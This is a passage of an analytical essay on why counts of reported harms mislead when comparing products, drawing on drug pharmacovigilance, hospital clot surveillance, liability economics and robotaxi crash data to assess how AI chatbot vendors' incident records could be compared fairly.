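Capture rates may also change as a product ages. In 1984 J.C.P. Weber described how British reports about a class of anti-inflammatory painkillers rose for two years after a drug's approval and then fell. If this "Weber effect" were general, a new product would look worse than an older rival because it was new, and the same could be true of a new chatbot.

Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, found little sign of the effect in recent American data. They followed 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010, which had 334,984 reports in total. On average, reports rose for about three quarters after approval and then stayed roughly level. Six of the 42 drugs with enough data to test showed a significant decline after the second year.

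They had no data on how many people were taking the drug, so a flat count of reports could hide a falling rate per patient if use was growing. They also cite an FDA study that adjusted for use and did not find the Weber effect either. *Diverging Safety Signals*, a study of three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy in the EU, found it for one of the three. Weber's own explanation was also narrower than the version people usually repeat. British guidelines at the time asked doctors to be especially watchful during a drug's first two years, and the later decline was in reports of mild reactions, while reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant.

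Safety warnings can prompt people to report problems they would otherwise have ignored. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) lists several earlier studies that found this. After an alert about cerivastatin, a statin used to lower cholesterol, FDA researchers saw a large increase in reports of muscle breakdown linked to statins. In Italy, three of four regulatory warnings led to more reports.

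Hoffman and colleagues looked for the effect across 100 drugs and mostly did not find it. For 43 of the drugs, they could also set a sham alert five quarters before the real one to see how much reports changed without an alert. They did the same for 61 pairs of a drug and a side effect named in an alert. The table shows how many drugs and pairs had an increase in reports of at least 50%.

| | After real alerts | After sham alerts |
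|---|---|---|
| All reports about a drug, two quarters | 7 of 43 | 7 of 43 |
| All reports about a drug, four quarters | 12 of 43 | 12 of 43 |
| Reports of the named side effect, two quarters | 10 of 61 | 14 of 61 |
| Reports of the named side effect, four quarters | 17 of 61 | 33 of 61 |

The last row suggests that real warnings reduced reporting, which is odd. The design probably explains part of this result. The four quarters after a sham alert are the four quarters before the real one, when a rise in reports may have prompted the FDA to act. Such a rise makes the sham alert look effective and raises the baseline for the real alert, so the comparison likely understates the effect of warnings on reporting of the side effects they name. Most of the researchers behind both papers also worked for AdverseEvents, a company whose business was analysing these reports.

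Lawsuits have a similar effect. In RAPS's *FDA officials explain when litigation can impact*, FDA officials Dal Pan and Muñoz say they expect litigation to keep producing reports that focus on particular drugs and side effects. Rule changes can have this effect too. In Germany, reports about ADHD medicines rose between 2017 and 2018, and *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* attributes this mainly to a new requirement that companies forward reports of non-serious side effects.

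Some drugs show the expected surge in reports and many do not, so it is hard to adjust for a product's age or publicity with a standard correction factor. An analyst has to check each case.

### Brand names collect the generics' reports

When a drug's patent expires, other companies can sell generic versions with the same active substance. Doctors and patients often still call these generics by the brand name, so a report that names the brand may count against the brand's manufacturer even when the patient took a generic.

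*Patterns in spontaneous adverse event reporting among branded and generic antiepileptic drugs* (Bohn, Kortepeter and colleagues, 2015) covers five epilepsy drugs before and after generics arrived. The brand's manufacturer sent most of the reports even when generics made up more than 90% of prescriptions. The researchers then read 2,500 of the written accounts to see which product the patient had taken. They identified a generic in 16% and the brand in less than 1%, and could not tell in 84%.

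A company that has under a tenth of prescriptions but sends over half of the reports has at least nine times as many reports per prescription as the rest of the market. An analyst who attributed each report to the company that sent it would conclude that the company's brand was at least nine times as dangerous as a chemically equivalent pill.

Chao, Skup and colleagues (2015), in *Nomenclature and Traceability Debate for Biosimilars*, compared FDA reports with insurance claims to test whether such a gap was real. They studied levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug sold as Keppra, and enoxaparin, a blood thinner sold as Lovenox. A report to the FDA needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, an event and a suspected drug, but no product code. A pharmacy's insurance claim carries a code that identifies the company, the product and the package.

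In the FDA reports, the brand's rate of adverse events per prescription rose after generics arrived, to about 10 times the generic rate for levetiracetam and 4 times for enoxaparin. In the insurance claims, the ratio between the brand and generic rates stayed almost constant. If Keppra, the brand-name levetiracetam, had become more dangerous than its generics, that ratio should have risen too. The better explanation is that people reported generic side effects under the brand name.

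Most of the researchers worked for AbbVie, which sold the brand-name biologic Humira. AbbVie therefore had a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that copies of biologic drugs should have distinguishable names. This is a reason to be cautious about the recommendation, but Bohn and colleagues, several of whom worked at the FDA, found the same problem.

AI has close equivalents of brand-name and generic drugs. Many companies can run copies of the same downloadable model, and a user who has a bad experience may know only the name of the app, or may call any chatbot "ChatGPT". The best-known vendor's incident count can then include incidents from products it had nothing to do with. The epilepsy study suggests that reading the accounts more carefully often won't fix this, because they don't contain the information needed to identify the vendor.

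### Companies that stay in touch with their patients

Some manufacturers run patient-support programmes, in which a nurse may phone to ask whether a patient is managing the injections, or the company may help with the cost. Companies rarely run these programmes to collect safety data, but staff may learn of a problem on any call. The programmes are the drug industry's nearest equivalent to telemetry because they raise the sponsor's detection rate without changing its rivals'.

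According to Jokinen, Walley and colleagues (2019), in *Pooling Different Safety Data Sources*, the number of adverse events that companies collect and report has been growing by 10% to 20% a year, and support programmes account for much of the increase. In Japan, companies' sales representatives also visit health professionals every two to four weeks during an initial period of close monitoring after launch, according to *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*.

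In *When More Is Less*, Klein, Scholl and colleagues examined what such contact adds to the data. They used text-mining software to search the Dutch national database's reports on three products for "precautionary reports", whose written accounts gave no sign that the drug had caused the event. These made up 89% of the 3,112 reports about an anaemia drug, 79% of the 2,555 about a bone-strengthening drug, and 59% of the 689 about a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs. For the bone drug, 98% of the precautionary reports clearly came from organised programmes.

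The most common event in all three groups was death. Many of the patients were seriously ill, and a company whose nurses phone cancer patients every month will eventually learn that some have died. Under European guidelines, a company should treat an event as a possible side effect unless it can rule out a causal link, which it often can't do because it knows too little about the patient. The company therefore reports the death, because it has to report serious events within 15 days or face penalties.

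Klein and colleagues chose products because they had many reported deaths, so the shares for an ordinary drug are probably lower. But all three companies seem to have followed the rules, and doing so produced many reports that mostly reflected how often the companies spoke to sick people.

The rules also leave room for companies to classify the same calls differently. Dal Pan's *Reporting adverse events from solicited sources* quotes FDA guidance that told companies to treat information from planned contact with patients like study data, and to report it only under stricter conditions. A programme that only reimburses patients falls under the ordinary rules for spontaneous reports. DIA Global Forum's *Building the Foundations* explains that if a company treats everything from its programmes as spontaneous, it will send many unnecessary urgent reports, such as one about a patient who was in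 a car crash. Treating everything as solicited reduces the number of urgent reports, but an inspector may object.

### Comparing proportions instead of counts

Since the counts can't be used for ranking, drug-safety researchers mostly check whether a particular side effect makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. This method, called disproportionality analysis, usually compares the drug with every other drug in the database, but it can also compare it with a single rival.

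Take a new pair of invented chatbot vendors.

| | Self-harm reports | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | a = 60 | b = 240 |
| Vendor B | c = 15 | d = 135 |

The reporting odds ratio compares the two rows:

**reporting odds ratio = (a/b) ÷ (c/d)**

For Vendor A, a/b is 60/240, or 0.25. For Vendor B, c/d is 15/135, or 0.111. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.25, so self-harm makes up a larger share of A's reports than of B's.

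The attraction of this ratio is that it can cancel out differences in exposure and capture. Suppose each capture rate is the product of a vendor factor and an event factor. The vendor factor, v, covers how well the company detects and reports harm in general. The event factor is t for self-harm and u for everything else, and it is the same for both companies. If A has exposure E and true harm rates s for self-harm and o for everything else, then:

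a = E × s × v × t

b = E × o × v × u

Dividing a by b removes both E and v and leaves (s/o) × (t/u). The same steps for B, with true harm rates s′ and o′, leave (s′/o′) × (t/u). Dividing one result by the other removes t/u as well:

**reporting odds ratio = (s/o) ÷ (s′/o′)**

Under this assumption, the ratio would still be correct even if A had ten times as many users as B and caught five times as large a share of every kind of harm.

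The usual 95% interval for this ratio runs from 1.2 to 4.1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Jokinen and colleagues mention a common rule of thumb for a similar measure, the proportional reporting ratio, in which a value above 2 is a reason to look closer. Here, that measure divides self-harm's share of A's reports (20%) by its share of B's (10%). The result is 2.0, which puts A right at the threshold.

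### What the ratio cannot detect

The ratio compares the mix of harms within each vendor, so it doesn't measure the overall level of harm and could miss even the most dangerous company in an industry. If A is twice as harmful as B in every category, A's s and o are both double B's, and the ratio is exactly 1.

The ratio can even rise when a product becomes safer. If A halved all its other harms and did nothing about self-harm, b would fall from 240 to 120 and the ratio would double to 4.5, making A look worse.

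The cancellation also fails when a company gets better at detecting one kind of harm. Suppose A had recently installed a classifier that doubled the share of self-harm cases it caught. Without the classifier, A would have had 30 self-harm reports instead of 60, and the ratio would have been 1.125, well within the range of chance. If A had instead installed a scam filter that added 300 scam reports, b would have risen to 540 and the ratio would have been 1.0, hiding a possible problem with self-harm.

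AI companies usually improve detection this way, one harm at a time. OpenAI's estimates of suicidal conversations and Anthropic's classifier for new abuse images each cover a single category. The algebra's assumption that a vendor's capture rate rises evenly across all harms is therefore less plausible for chatbots.

The "everything else" category can also distort the comparison because it mixes harms that are easy to detect with harms that are hard to detect. Suppose two vendors each have 20 recorded self-harm cases and 100 true cases of other harm. The first vendor's other cases are all fraud, half of which get reported, and the second's are all emotional dependency, 5% of which get reported. The first has 50 other reports and the second has 5, so the ratio is 0.1, even though both vendors have the same number of self-harm reports and caused the same number of other harms. An analyst can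 reduce the problem by comparing vendors that sell similar products or by using a narrower comparison category.

Klein and colleagues showed how much these distortions matter by running the standard screening on real data for their three products twice, with and without the precautionary reports. In this screening, a signal is a pair of drug and side effect whose ratio passes the Dutch centre's threshold.

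| | Anaemia drug | Bone drug | Lung drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals with all reports | 54 | 175 | 64 |
| Signals that disappeared without precautionary reports | 27 | 101 | 26 |
| New signals that appeared | 16 | 8 | 5 |
| Signals without precautionary reports | 43 | 82 | 43 |

Between 41% and 58% of the original signals disappeared, including some that were obviously useless, such as "euthanasia" and "hospice care". The 29 new signals are more worrying, because the extra reports had been hiding them, and Klein and colleagues judged that 21 needed further evaluation. The exercise shows that a company's diligence can both create false alarms and hide real ones, although the software could misclassify reports, so some of the lost signals may have been real.

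Combining reports from two sources can create a signal even when neither source contains one. Jokinen and colleagues constructed an example with an imaginary drug and side effect.

| | Share of reports that mention the side effect: the drug | The same share: other drugs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous reports | 100 of 20,000 (0.5%) | 525 of 105,000 (0.5%) | 1.0 |
| Solicited reports | 200 of 20,000 (1%) | 150 of 15,000 (1%) | 1.0 |
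| Both together | 300 of 40,000 (0.75%) | 675 of 120,000 (0.56%) | 1.3 |

The drug looks risky in the combined data only because half of its reports come from the solicited source, compared with an eighth for other drugs, and reports from that source mention the side effect more often. In other simulations, where the true ratio was 3, pooling made the estimate noticeably lower. Jokinen and most of the co-authors worked for drug companies, which would benefit from having to report less, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

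The practical remedy is to separate reports by source and calculate a ratio within each. For chatbots, that would mean separating users' complaints from the flags raised by the company's own software. Few public AI datasets make this possible. Anthropic comes closest, because it states how many of its reports of child abuse material came from matching known images and how many from a classifier.

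Even a well-designed comparison of reports gives limited evidence about which product is riskier. *Comparison of Hemorrhagic Risk between Prasugrel and Clopidogrel* compared bleeding reports for two drugs that prevent blood clots, using Japanese and American data and adjusting for age, sex and other medicines. Prasugrel appeared worse, but the paper warns that the difference might come from unreported factors such as medical history, and that the true risk cannot be evaluated without the patients' clinical details. READUS-PV, a 2024 guideline for reporting disproportionality studies, similarly treats a high ratio as a reason to investigate and says researchers should not present it as a rate of harm or as proof of cause.

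According to the FDA, its staff read the full accounts in the reports, remove duplicates, apply a uniform definition of the condition and assess whether the drug was responsible. Similarly, NHTSA studied how individual Autopilot crashes happened instead of relying on Tesla's share of the total.

### Starting with the patients

Active surveillance avoids much of the problem by starting from people who took the drug, whether or not anyone suspected a side effect. The FDA's Sentinel system uses insurance claims and electronic health records covering more than 300 million people in the United States. An analyst can select everyone who filled a prescription for a drug, calculate what share were later hospitalized for, say, internal bleeding, and compare that with the share among similar people who took a different drug.

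This supplies the exposure data that spontaneous reports lack. Harms also enter the data when a patient seeks treatment and the hospital bills for it, so the manufacturer's diligence has little influence on what is recorded. The insurance data that Chao and colleagues used work in the same way. For levetiracetam, they found 1,061 relevant adverse events in the FDA reports, against about 16 million prescriptions nationally. The claims database covered only about 900,000 prescriptions but contained 93,006 such events.

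Most of those 93,006 events may have been unrelated to the drug, because people who take epilepsy medicine also fall ill for other reasons. Active surveillance therefore depends on a fair comparison group. It also misses harms that do not lead to a medical bill. Chao and colleagues left out nausea, headaches and colds because doctors were unlikely to code them on a claim. Medical records also have detection bias, because hospitals that test more patients for a complication find more of it.

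The FDA uses Sentinel alongside spontaneous reports because each finds things the other misses. A doctor can report a strange reaction that nobody had thought to look for. Sentinel is better at showing whether a suspected reaction is more common among people who take the drug.

### AI medical devices

Medical devices that use AI already fall under the FDA's reporting rules, so they directly test how well this kind of system works for AI. In 2025 Babic and colleagues found that reports about these devices in MAUDE, the FDA's device database, were concentrated in very few products.

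Those few products don't necessarily do nearly all the harm, because some failures are much easier to notice than others. A patient with diabetes may see at once that a glucose reading makes no sense. If a program misses a tumour on a scan, the radiologist may miss it too, and when someone finds the tumour a year later, people may not think of the software. A device with no reports could be very safe, or its failures could look like human error.

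Some concentration is normal in drug data too. Of the 62 drugs in the study of the Weber effect, the stop-smoking drug varenicline accounted for 17% of the reports. But extreme concentration undermines disproportionality. If one product supplies most of the reports in a category, the ratio for every other product mainly compares it with that product, and will change whenever that product's manufacturer changes how it reports.

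The FDA planned to move device reports into its new system by the end of May 2026 and to publish them in real time. That makes the reports easier to find, but it doesn't help people recognise failures in the first place.

### What AI companies lack

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose that the United States build a similar reporting system for AI in general. They warn that broad or vague reporting duties could overwhelm it with poor reports, a risk the Dutch data also suggest. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had led to missing incidents and data that nobody could compare.

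Much of the drug regulators' caution applies unchanged to AI, including their refusal to infer a rate of harm from a count of reports. Disproportionality can also be useful as a screen. If self-harm accounts for an unusually large share of one chatbot's reports, that is a good reason to read them.

The statistical methods are harder to transfer because they depend on things AI lacks, such as prescriptions. These gave Chao and colleagues a monthly figure for each product's use, which they could compare with its reports. OpenAI publishes its number of weekly users, but that total does not show how many people talk to ChatGPT about their health or for how long.

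Drug safety also has product codes. A pharmacy's claim identifies the exact package, but the model behind an AI app may change from one week to the next, and the user has no label to check. Drug reports also use a standard international vocabulary for medical events, so "seizure" means much the same in one company's reports as in another's, whereas AI companies each define their own categories.

AI incident reporting also has no equivalent of the doctor. Health professionals see many patients, know what normally happens to them and have some training in what to report. In the study of the Weber effect, they sent 90% of the reports about the HIV drug darunavir, but only 21% of those about varenicline. The witness to a chatbot incident is usually the user, who may be a child, be in crisis, or not think of the conversation as harmful.

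Active surveillance would be the most valuable practice to copy, and the hardest. Sentinel works because the same insurance and medical records can show both that someone received a drug and that the person later became ill. A chatbot company knows who used its product and what it said to them but rarely learns what happened next, while a hospital that treats a patient for self-harm usually has no record of his chatbot conversations. An AI version of Sentinel would have to link people's medical records to some of their most private conversations.

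## Do companies that look harder for harm pay for it?

A company with a long incident record can argue that it looks harder for harm than its rivals and is penalised for it. This defence assumes that looking harder raises the number of recorded harms, and that the longer record brings penalties heavy enough to discourage looking. Studies of hospitals provide good evidence for the first claim. The second rests mainly on economic theory, and the experience of AI companies so far supports it only weakly.

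### Hospitals that scan more find more blood clots

Blood clots can form in the deep veins after surgery and can kill if they reach the lungs. Some cause no obvious symptoms, so doctors find them only with a scan. US hospitals' clot rates are published as a measure of quality.

Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues tested whether these rates depend on how often doctors scan (*Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, 2013). They used insurance claims for 954,926 discharges after 11 types of major operation at 2,786 hospitals in 2009 and 2010, and divided the hospitals into four groups by their use of scans. The last row of the table follows from the other two.

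| | Quarter of hospitals that scanned least | Quarter that scanned most |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 discharges | 32 | 167 |
| Recorded clots per 1,000 discharges, adjusted for patients' risk | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Recorded clots per 100 scans | 16 | 8 |

The hospitals that scanned most had 2.7 times the clot rate of those that scanned least, and the rate rose at each step between them. They also found half as many clots per scan, which suggests that they were also checking patients with less obvious symptoms. If they had scanned more only because their patients developed more clots, each scan should have found about as many clots as at other hospitals.

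Hospitals with better facilities and more accreditations followed the rules on preventing blood clots slightly more often than those with the fewest (95.5% compared with 93.3%), but they recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 compared with 4.8). A patient who used the recorded clot rates to choose a hospital could easily have picked the wrong one.

Critics questioned the results because both the clot counts and the risk adjustment came from administrative data, as *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* (2014) acknowledges. Billing codes contain little information about how ill a patient was, and large, well-equipped hospitals may treat sicker people, so some of the gap could be real.

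Looking harder can also reduce the number of harms counted against a hospital. The US government's indicator for blood clots in surgical patients, which is used in ranking hospitals and imposing financial penalties, leaves out a clot if the hospital's records mark it as present on admission. Surti, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *The role of early venous duplex screening in improving patient safety indicator-12*, studied 10,498 surgical patients at a Los Angeles hospital who had a vein scan within 48 hours of arriving. The indicator counted 196 of them as having a clot that the hospital might have prevented, but the early scan had already found a deep clot in 41 of those. Many of these clots probably predated the operation. A hospital that scans high-risk patients on arrival and records the results properly could keep such cases out of its count. Similarly, a chatbot company might keep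 a complaint out of its count if conversation logs showed that its product never gave the advice the user complained about.

### Is a high reporting rate a good sign?

England's National Health Service (NHS) has treated a high number of reports as a good sign. Its staff use a national system, largely voluntarily, to report incidents that harmed patients or could have. NHS England's *Patient safety incident reporting continues to improve* (2015) described the yearly rise in reports as "actually a good thing". It said that a low rate might reflect under-reporting and a high rate might reflect greater openness. The hospital regulator treated low rates as a concern.

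Two hospital studies provide some evidence for this view. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied eight hospital units and found that detected drug errors were more common where staff rated their unit and its nurse manager more highly. She had expected better-led units to have fewer errors, and suggested that the detected rate may depend more on people's willingness to report errors than on how many they make. Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, found that English hospitals with higher reporting rates had better staff survey results on safety culture and better ratings for managing risk.

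But neither Hutchinson and colleagues nor a larger, later study found that hospitals with more reports had lower death rates. In the later study, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) examined 5.9 million reports from 148 hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. For 2011, they compared each trust's reports per 100 admissions with other measures of quality. Reporting rates had almost no correlation with death rates (-0.01) and no significant link to patients' ratings of their care.

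Trusts whose staff said management encouraged reporting reported more, but the correlation was only 0.26, so encouragement accounts for about 7% of the variation in the trusts' rankings. The finding is also partly circular, because a survey question about reporting should predict reporting. A hospital that reports the same kind of fall every week may be failing to prevent falls even though it reports them well.

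The lack of a link between reporting rates and death rates does not prove that reporting is useless. Howell and colleagues acknowledge that their mortality measure is only weakly related to avoidable deaths. They also cite a study of patients' case notes in which the national system had picked up only 5% of the errors that caused harm. They conclude that nobody should use reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is, which rules out both praising and blaming a hospital for a high rate.

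A new reporting system can change even the number of deaths recorded. According to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)*, the average number of fatal incidents recorded each month rose from 558 under the old national system to 1,273 under its replacement, while incidents without harm rose by only 3%. NHS England thinks a real increase in harm is unlikely, and suggests that staff may be coding incidents less accurately in the new system or that different kinds of organisation are using it.

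Howell and colleagues also found weak evidence that punishment discourages reporting. Trusts whose staff said that management punished people involved in incidents had slightly lower reporting rates (correlation -0.18). But this finding is about punishing employees, and a company that faces fines and lawsuits may respond differently.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen (1994) set out the main argument that penalties can discourage companies from looking for harm. She considered a company that is liable for every crime its employees commit, however hard it tried to stop them. Closer monitoring deters some crimes, which reduces the company's liability, but it also makes the remaining crimes more likely to come to light, which increases that liability. The company will monitor too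 little if the second effect is larger.

The same can happen with an AI product. Suppose a vendor's product causes 100 harms a year. Regulators, courts or customers discover 20% of them, and each discovered harm costs the vendor one unit in fines, damages or lost business, so the vendor loses 20 units a year.

The vendor then installs a monitoring system that lets it fix some faults early, which prevents 30 harms. The system also leaves records that outsiders eventually see, so they discover 80% of the remaining 70 harms. The vendor now pays 56 units, nearly three times as much, although its product causes 30% fewer harms.

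Larger fines would not help. If each discovered harm cost two units, the vendor would pay 40 without monitoring and 112 with it, so monitoring would add 72 units to its bill instead of 36. To make monitoring worthwhile, the law or the market would have to impose smaller penalties for harms the vendor had monitored for. Ignoring the cost of monitoring, the penalty for each harm would have to fall to 20/56, or about 36%, of the full amount. If monitoring cost 5 units and the full penalty were one unit per harm, it would have to fall to 15/56, or about 27%.

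Companies have more reason to avoid some kinds of safety work than others. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) distinguish preventive measures, which make wrongdoing harder or less rewarding, from policing measures, which make it more likely that the authorities will punish it. Liability regardless of fault encourages prevention but has "perverse effects" on policing. For a chatbot company, training a model to refuse questions about lethal doses is prevention. Running a classifier that flags harmful conversations is closer to policing, because each flag creates a record that a court might later demand. A company that fears lawsuits could therefore spend heavily on making its model safer and very little on finding out where it fails.

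Arlen and Kraakman analyzed deliberate wrongdoing by employees, but they say their analysis also applies, with some changes, to accidents for which a company is liable regardless of fault. It is still uncertain how far AI companies are liable for what their products do, so we can use the theory to identify what could go wrong, but not to estimate how often it does.

### Whether to report a known harm

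Once a company has found a harm, it must decide whether to tell anyone. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled this choice. Suppose that the authorities would discover the harm with probability *p* and then impose a penalty *s*. Silence then costs *p* × *s* on average. If a company that reports the harm itself pays a smaller penalty *r*, it gains nothing from silence when

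**r ≤ p × s**

If the chance of discovery is 20% and the full penalty is one unit, the company will report only if it loses no more than 0.2 units by doing so. It might accept a slightly larger loss to avoid the uncertainty.

If the fine for reporting (*r*) equals the chance of being caught (*p*) times the full fine (*s*), a company expects to pay the same amount whether or not it reports. The law therefore deters harm just as strongly as before, and the authorities save the cost of investigating companies that come forward. Kaplow and Shavell thought the discounts offered in practice were often too small. For example, a company that gets 30% off for reporting has no financial reason to report unless its chance of being caught is at least 70%.

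The model applies only to harm the company already knows about, so it can explain a low reporting rate but not a low detection rate. Arlen's argument applies to detection, but only if people outside the company learn what it finds. The invented vendor would have a third choice if it could keep its findings private.

| The vendor's choice | Harms | Share that outsiders discover | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
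| Do not monitor | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Monitor, and the findings come out | 70 | 80% | 56 |
| Monitor, and the findings stay private | 70 | 20% | 14 |

Private monitoring costs a vendor the least, because the vendor can fix problems early without lengthening its incident record. Heavy penalties may therefore lead companies to stop publishing instead of to stop looking. Persuading them to publish would also take a larger reduction in the penalty. Cutting it to 36% of the full amount would make monitoring worthwhile for a vendor whose findings always become public, but a vendor that could keep its findings private would report them only if the penalty fell to 20%.

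Secrecy is risky, however, because employees can leak documents and courts can order companies to hand them over. If a concealed harm had a 20% chance of coming out and the penalty were then five units instead of one, silence would cost the vendor one unit on average, the same as reporting the harm and paying the full one-unit penalty.

### What has happened to AI companies that disclosed

Amazon is the clearest example of a company that suffered for looking harder. Its reports of child abuse images in training data led to months of bad publicity, which was partly its own fault, and questions from a senator. Amazon still kept its checks and added human reviewers.

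The AI Incident Database added an entry on OpenAI because the company published an estimate of how often users have suicidal conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic later shared data on users' chats with outside researchers but not with the public. They may have been wary of publicity, but protecting users' privacy would be enough to explain the choice.

NHTSA used Tesla's own reports against it, drawing heavily on crashes the company had reported when it investigated Autopilot. Tesla opposed the reporting rule, but most of its crash reports continued to come from its telemetry. NHTSA's audit of Tesla's late reports shows that slow reporting brings scrutiny too.

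Insurers could reward monitoring by charging careful companies less, but they do not yet seem good at telling which companies are careful. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous AI agents. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, and a blanket exclusion neither rewards nor penalizes a company for monitoring well.

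Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers base prices partly on an AI system's safeguards and its performance in tests. This would reduce the penalty for looking for harm, because a company with good monitoring could get a lower price even if that monitoring had added incidents to its record.

The evidence that AI companies are penalized for looking harder for harm is thin. Amazon, OpenAI and Tesla faced bad publicity or scrutiny over what they disclosed, but none of these cases shows a company that monitored less as a result. Fear may well discourage disclosure, as the AI Incident Database's founder and others believe. A cut in monitoring would be hard to see from outside, because a company that decides not to build a detection system has no reason to announce it.

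### When looking pays

A company that does not look for harms can also pay heavily, because outsiders may find them anyway. The invented vendor avoids monitoring only because outsiders would find just 20% of its harms. If journalists, doctors and lawyers found more than 56% of the 100 harms, monitoring would be cheaper than not monitoring, even without a discount. Outsiders may find close to that share of fatal car crashes, but probably not of cases of emotional dependence on a chatbot. Companies therefore have the least reason to look for the harms that outsiders are least likely to notice.

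Courts and customers may also treat a company more harshly if it could have found a harm but chose not to look. If each discovered harm cost the unmonitored vendor 2.8 units instead of one, its 20 discovered harms would cost 56 units, the same total as with monitoring.

Monitoring also lets a company repair a fault before it does more damage. Kaplow and Shavell make a similar point about toxic spills, where an early report can help limit the harm. In the example, monitoring prevents 30% of harms, but it would have to prevent more than 75% to pay for itself in lower penalties. A reduction that large is plausible for some AI products. If a single fault in a chatbot causes harm every day, a company that finds it in the first month and corrects it for all users at once can prevent most of the year's harm. Such a reduction is much less plausible if the harms have many different causes.

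A company that monitors well can still have a dangerous product, so better monitoring can be an excuse for a high incident count. NHTSA, for example, rejected telemetry as a full explanation for Tesla's crash reports. A company that makes this defence should be able to support it with data. It could show that it finds fewer harms per check as it checks more, as happened in the hospitals. It could also state how many of its incidents outsiders reported independently, including any its own systems had already found.

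Suppose two companies have similar products and equal use. The first has 300 recorded incidents and the second has 50, but outsiders independently reported 60 of the first company's incidents and 40 of the second's. Better monitoring by the first company could then explain most of the gap between 300 and 50. It would not explain why outsiders reported 50% more incidents at the first company, but that might be because the first company is better known.

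## Do exposure figures and severity thresholds make companies comparable?

A count of recorded incidents is the product of exposure, harm rate, detection rate and reporting rate, and only the harm rate measures how dangerous a product is. Dividing the count by exposure removes the effect of exposure. Counting only severe harms should bring the detection and reporting rates close to 100% for every company. Comparing one company's counts over time cancels those two rates if they stay constant.

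### Dividing by miles, users or conversations

Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that crashes involving Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, tripled in Los Angeles, but that its fleet had grown and its crashes per mile had fallen. Measuring crashes per mile helps readers avoid mistaking fleet growth for greater danger.

Dividing incident counts by exposure does not correct for uneven capture, because the recorded rate is the harm rate multiplied by the capture rate. The hypothetical Vendors A and B had equal exposure, so the safer Vendor A still looks 3.6 times as dangerous per session as Vendor B.

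The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. Take two more invented companies that capture every harm.

| | Companion app | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 10 million |
| Conversations | 100 million | 100 million |
| Harms | 50 | 100 |
| Harms per million users | 50 | 10 |
| Harms per million conversations | 0.5 | 1 |

A parent choosing an app for a child would want the rate per user, since heavy use is part of the risk. Someone comparing how the two systems behave would prefer the rate per conversation. But most of the assistant's conversations may be about recipes and spreadsheets, which offer little opportunity for serious harm.

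Mengesha and colleagues avoid this in their study of self-harm by counting only conversations in which users seek support about it. This unit is fairer, but only the vendor can count such conversations. It needs a classifier to find them, so uneven detection can distort the denominator too. If the classifier misses half of these conversations, exposure looks half as large and the harm rate twice as high, unless the vendor also misses half of the harms.

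Some miles are also riskier than others. According to Waymo, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of Phoenix where it operates and 6.71 in San Francisco. A robotaxi company that worked only in Phoenix could look more than three times as safe as an equally good competitor in San Francisco. The type of road matters as much as the city. Tesla estimates that the average American driver has one major collision every 1.5 million miles on highways and every 505,000 miles on other roads.

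Both sides of a comparison must also count the same thing. Police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in the United States in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the right benchmark is 3.3. Against 1.9, a fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would look almost twice as dangerous.

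Companies usually hold the exposure figures, and few publish them. NHTSA does not ask for mileage, and Waymo is the only company that volunteers its driverless miles, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. California's regulators have collected some mileage themselves, which made it possible for people outside the companies to compare two robotaxi companies in San Francisco with human Uber drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made that comparison and found that Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers and that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a significantly higher one.

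### How Waymo matches its crashes with human ones

Waymo cites NHTSA estimates that 60% of human drivers' property-damage crashes and 32% of their injury crashes are never reported to police, though it gives the first figure as 69.7% elsewhere on the same page. Waymo itself must report much smaller collisions. In 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. If an analyst compared all of Waymo's reports with police records of human drivers' crashes, Waymo would look worse than it is, for the same reason as Vendor A.

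Waymo therefore compares only crashes that reach the same level of severity. For crashes with any injury, it compares its own Standing General Order reports with police-reported human crashes, which it adjusts upwards for the 32% missing from police reports. For airbag deployments, it uses the police figures without a correction. For serious injuries and deaths, it requests the police reports on its own crashes, so that police officers judge the severity of both Waymo and human crashes.

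To match locations, the human benchmark covers passenger vehicles on surface streets in the areas where Waymo operates, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police data do not count such vehicles either.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table gives its results.

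| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
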